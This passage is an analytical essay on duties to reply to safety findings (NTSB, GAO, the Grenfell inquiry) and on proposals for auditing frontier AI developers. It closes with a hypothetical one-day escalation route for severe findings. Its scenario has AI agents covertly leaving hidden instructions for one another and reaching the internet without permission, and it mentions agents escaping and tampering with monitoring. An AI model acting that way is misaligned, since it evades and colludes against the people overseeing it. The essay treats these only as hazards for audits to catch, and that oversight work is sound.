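Other oversight bodies can also require a reply. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites but cannot order repairs. The Energy Secretary must accept or reject its recommendations in writing, normally within 45 days, and must explain a final rejection to Congress. Federal agencies have 180 days to tell congressional committees what they are doing about recommendations from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. In England and Wales, a coroner who believes that action could prevent future deaths must report this to someone with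 the power to act. The recipient has 56 days to reply, but there is no fine for missing the deadline.

Transport law requires only the Secretary of Transportation to reply within 90 days. The NTSB can only ask cities, states and manufacturers to reply, within 30 days if the recommendation is urgent. Its main way to press them is a public grade, which the NTSB's *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* describes. A recommendation starts as "Open—Await Response". Once a reply arrives, the board usually classifies the recommendation as open or closed, and the response as acceptable or unacceptable. Recipients can propose a different remedy, but the board decides whether it meets the same safety objective. At Texas City, by contrast, maintenance staff could close their own jobs before the work was finished.

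### What the closure rates measure

The NTSB has issued 15,682 recommendations since 1967 and closed 82% of them as acceptable, according to its *FY2025 Performance and Accountability Report*. On 30 September 2025, another 1,143 were open, including 454 about highways. The board had closed the remaining tenth, roughly, in some other way. During 2025 it recorded 67 acceptable closures and nine unacceptable ones, according to its *Safety Recommendations* page. Similarly, in the early 2020s, agencies had typically carried out about three-quarters of the GAO's recommendations after four years.

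These rates are high for bodies that cannot give orders, but they don't show how quickly anyone acted. The NTSB's figure covers almost 60 years, and a recommendation usually takes several years to close. A new paragraph in a manual also counts as much as a redesigned aircraft, so a board that asked only for cheap and popular changes would score better than one that asked for what was needed.

Even when a company does what the NTSB recommends and the board closes the recommendation, safety may depend on people the board never hears from. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed in Washington State, killing all ten people on board, after part of its tail controls unscrewed in flight. A lock ring was missing. On the NTSB's recommendation, the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, changed its maintenance manual to require mechanics to fit a new ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism. It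 also warned operators about unapproved seals. The board closed its three recommendations to the company in April 2026. The company did what the board asked, although US law did not require it to reply, but the protection still depends on mechanics following the manual.

Recommendations from the same accident can be acted on at very different speeds. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March, and its *Annual Report to Congress 2025* records that the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB issued 50 more after finishing its investigation in early 2026. Six months later it credited Congress with historic steps but complained that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to being addressed. Some delay was likely, since the later recommendations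 probably include slower and more expensive changes. A 90-day deadline could not prevent that delay because it applies only to the reply.

### Lakanal House and Grenfell Tower

In July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London, killed six people. The coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote in March 2013 to Eric Pickles, the minister responsible for building regulations in England. She recommended, among other things, that his department review its fire safety guidance, including its advice on fire spreading over the outside of a building. Pickles replied in May, within the deadline, and said the department would revise the guidance by 2016–17.

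The department had still not published the revision when fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower in west London on 14 June 2017, killing 72 people.

In its final report of September 2024, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the department had shown no urgency about the coroner's recommendation. Officials had not clearly explained to Pickles what he would have to do to comply with it. The inquiry also found that the government's campaign to cut regulation had so dominated the department's thinking that the department neglected or delayed matters of life and death.

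Clearer guidance might not have prevented the fire, since the inquiry also found that companies had been dishonest about the cladding and insulation they sold. But the case is still discouraging about the duty to reply. A cabinet minister received the finding and answered on time, but the coroner then had no further role, and nobody outside the department was responsible for checking each year whether the new guidance was ready. The inquiry recommended that the government keep a public record of what it does about recommendations from coroners, public inquiries and parliamentary committees, explain its refusals, and report to Parliament every year. The US rule on airline recommendations already works much like this.

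A duty to reply can lead recipients who would otherwise stay silent to promise action, but someone else has to check whether they keep that promise. Two proposals for AI companies would have auditors do much of this checking.

### Internal auditors who report to the board

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers set up an internal audit department like those that banks and listed companies already have. A chief audit executive would run it and report directly to the board. Each year the executive would rank the company's risks and propose an audit plan for the board to approve. Unlike the safety reports at BP, an internal auditor's findings would not have to pass through the managers they concerned.

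The European code of practice for AI gives companies a reason to consider this. It requires signatories to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that the company manages systemic risks adequately, but lets signatories decide who does the checking.

Gomez and colleagues divide the possible audits into three levels:

- Model audits check what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. They give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest.
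- System audits check the surrounding controls, such as monitoring, access and incident response.
- Governance audits check who makes decisions and on what information. They are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but can miss technical faults. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, and attackers still got in through a known flaw that nobody had patched.

An audit of OpenAI's tests in June 2026 would have needed the second and third levels. In a system audit, auditors could have checked whether anyone acted on the monitoring tool's alerts. In a governance audit, they could have checked who had the authority to stop a test.

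The usual annual audit cycle would be too slow for much of this work, since developers release major models about every 110 days. Gomez and colleagues suggest rapid reviews for urgent problems, but these take six to eight weeks, and only 14 days passed between OpenAI's alert of 27 June and the attack on Hugging Face. Internal auditors are therefore better suited to testing the emergency procedures in advance than to passing on urgent warnings.

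The findings go to management and the board, and the auditors follow up on repairs. In a hypothetical example from Gomez and colleagues, a company deletes conversation records before its investigators can use them. The audit report grades the problem as medium, recommends keeping the records longer, and names an owner in the information security team. Management's response has a due date but is also subject to legal review. The auditors would need evidence of the repair before closing the finding.

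The example sets no consequence for missing the date. Gomez and colleagues also leave open how internal auditors, outside evaluators, safety teams and the board should divide the work. They think an internal chief who brings in outside specialists would be the most flexible arrangement, but want more research on the best mix. The earlier *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) warned that senior managers could capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice. It also suggested that internal auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers, which might have helped the two OpenAI employees whose emails to executives achieved nothing.

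Hospitals in the Netherlands already send audit results to their boards. *Important factors for effective patient safety governance auditing* describes a survey of all 89 acute care hospitals in the country between November 2014 and January 2015. The hospitals audited each department about once every four years, and the audit team sent its report to the head of the department. Some hospitals also discussed the results in their regular planning and control meetings. In the others, a board might receive a bad result without a fixed occasion to decide what to do about it.

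The survey collected opinions about what makes an audit effective, so it cannot show whether departments fixed more faults because the board was informed. *Effects of auditing patient safety in hospital care* presents the design of a study to evaluate such audits. In the system it describes, trained employees audit a department other than their own, which gives them some independence at little cost. An AI developer could do the same, but it would face the same risk of shared blind spots as BP.

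### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on outside auditors. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs in the table are the paper's own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Duration and cost | A conclusion the auditor might reach | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
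| 1: limited | A few weeks; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company followed its own rules before a particular release | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
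| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | New methods of evasion; compromised hardware |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI is long enough for level 2. But level 2 also calls for interviews with staff across the company, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview.

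The levels matter most when an audit finds no problem. An auditor needs deep access to establish that a company has no secret training run, but one log file may be enough to prove that an agent escaped. So a company should not be able to dismiss a severe finding on the grounds that the audit lasted only three weeks.

Under the proposal, the board and the relevant executives would get the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. The public would learn the audit's scope, level and conclusions, but not necessarily what the auditor recommended or whether the company followed the recommendations.

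Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors and having the auditor record any objections the companies raise. Disputes that remain would go to a quick process such as arbitration. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditors may do. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the company changed something they depended on, such as the model or its safeguards.

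A new body, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their credentials. Congress created that board after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The new body would supervise auditors but would not check whether companies fix the problems they find. The reporting rules specify who should read a finding but not who must answer it or by when. Brundage and colleagues also leave open which changes should invalidate an audit's conclusion, what standards auditors should apply, and how to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors.

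### A route for one severe finding

Neither proposal alone would have stopped OpenAI's test on 27 June, but parts of both could be combined with the duty to reply. Suppose an auditor finds that AI agents in an internal training run are leaving hidden instructions for one another in a shared file store, and have used those instructions to reach the internet without permission. The following route would give the company a day to respond.

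At 10 a.m. on Monday, the auditor sends the finding to the vice president in charge of training, who can stop the run, and to a deputy in case she is unreachable. The company named both of them before the audit began. The auditor also sends copies to the chief audit executive, who records the finding, and to the chair of the board's safety committee. The auditor keeps the facts, the grade and the recommendation separate so that a dispute over the grade does not delay the facts.

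A regulator also receives a one-paragraph notice on Monday. It states that a severe finding exists and who must answer it by when, but leaves out technical details that could help an attacker.

By 10 a.m. on Tuesday, the vice president must have stated in writing, under her own name, whether she accepts the finding, accepts part of it or refuses it. An acceptance must include a date for the repair, and a refusal must explain why the hazard is tolerable. A reply that mentions only the release schedule would not count as an answer.

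If the vice president has not answered, engineers must cut the agents' access to the shared store and to outside networks. Training that needs neither can continue. Only the chair of the safety committee can lift the restriction early. This prevents the vice president from waiving it herself, the way NASA's booster manager waived his own launch constraint.

If she has refused, the restriction does not start automatically, but the safety committee must uphold or overrule her by Thursday. The auditor sends the regulator the full finding after a refusal or a missed deadline.

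Two weeks after the repair, the auditor returns without notice, plants harmless test messages in the file store and tries the old route to the internet. Only the auditor can close the finding. The contract must include payment for this visit from the start, whatever the auditor finds.

A one-day deadline is strict compared with those in other fields, but the NTSB's deadlines would have been too slow for the alert of 27 June. They would have given OpenAI until 27 July, two weeks after the attack ended, to send an urgent reply, and until 25 September to send an ordinary one. An attack already in progress would need a deadline even shorter than a day, such as the 30 minutes in OpenAI's rule.

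Most parts of the route exist somewhere, but nobody is known to have tried them together at an AI company.

| Part | Precedent | What is untested |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipient | The Transportation Secretary, for NTSB recommendations | Naming an executive at an AI developer before an audit starts |
| Deadline | 90 days for the Secretary; 72 hours for AI incident reports in New York and Illinois from 2027 | Giving a company 24 hours to answer an auditor |
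| Written acceptance or refusal | The Secretary's timetable or reasons | Publishing enough of the reasons when they involve trade secrets |
| Default restriction | OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts | A restriction that starts because nobody answered an audit finding |
| Recipient outside the company | A 2003 law on certain transport recommendations: the NTSB had to alert Congress if a progress report was 30 days late | A regulator able to judge a technical AI finding within days |
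| Check by the original auditor | Follow-up by internal auditors; repeat measurements by other technicians in Gujarat | An outside auditor with the sole right to close a finding |

A precedent for a rule doesn't show that the rule works. OpenAI's rule is only months old, and the 2003 law covered three subjects for a few years.

The outside recipient probably adds the most. Suppose executives mishandle 30% of severe findings, and a regulator who hears about them gets half of those corrected. The share that fails then drops to 15%. The auditor has to send the notice because, if the company controlled it, the executives who ignored a finding might also delay telling the regulator, and much of that gain would disappear.

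### Lawsuits, softened grades and disputed stops

A company's lawyers would probably dislike this route because, if an agent later harmed someone, the victim could show a jury a written warning with an executive's signed refusal. Lawyers might advise auditors to give bad news by phone, which would leave as poor a record as NASA's spoken briefing to North American Aviation in 1966.

Lawmakers could reduce the fear of lawsuits without hiding the hazard. US law already keeps the NTSB's accident reports out of civil suits for damages. A similar rule could protect an auditor's finding and the company's reply, while still letting courts examine the logs and the company's actions. It should not stop regulators from using either document. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad legal protection in return for shallow audits, which would leave almost everyone else worse off.

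Brundage and colleagues worry more about lawsuits against auditors, who have far less money than the companies they audit. A developer whose share price fell after a bad report might sue, and auditors who feared this could avoid the riskiest systems. They would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow professional standards, provided that victims can still hold someone responsible.

An auditor may also hesitate to grade a finding "severe" when that grade triggers a 24-hour deadline. Findings might then cluster just below the top grade, as the dust readings in Gujarat did below the legal limit. The best protection is to define the grade by facts, for example by classing any unauthorised internet access by an agent as severe, so that the auditor has little to decide.

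Some findings will still need judgement. A second auditor could grade a random sample of them without seeing the first auditor's grades, and the company could publish how many findings received each grade. Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. A narrow default restriction also helps, because an auditor will find it easier to cut off a file store than to halt a model that cost a billion dollars.

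The company may believe the auditor has the finding's grade wrong. An arbitrator with technical knowledge, chosen by both sides before the audit, could settle the dispute within a couple of days. Any restriction would stay in place until then. If the company won, the finding would get a lower grade and a longer deadline but stay on the record.

Mistaken stops would delay training runs. If an auditor issued ten severe findings a year, two were wrong, and each wrong one restricted a training run for two days, the company would lose four days. Many executives could accept that. With a hundred severe findings and the same error rate, it would lose 40 days, and staff would soon look for ways around the rule. The route can only work if severe findings are rare, so less serious faults need a slower route.
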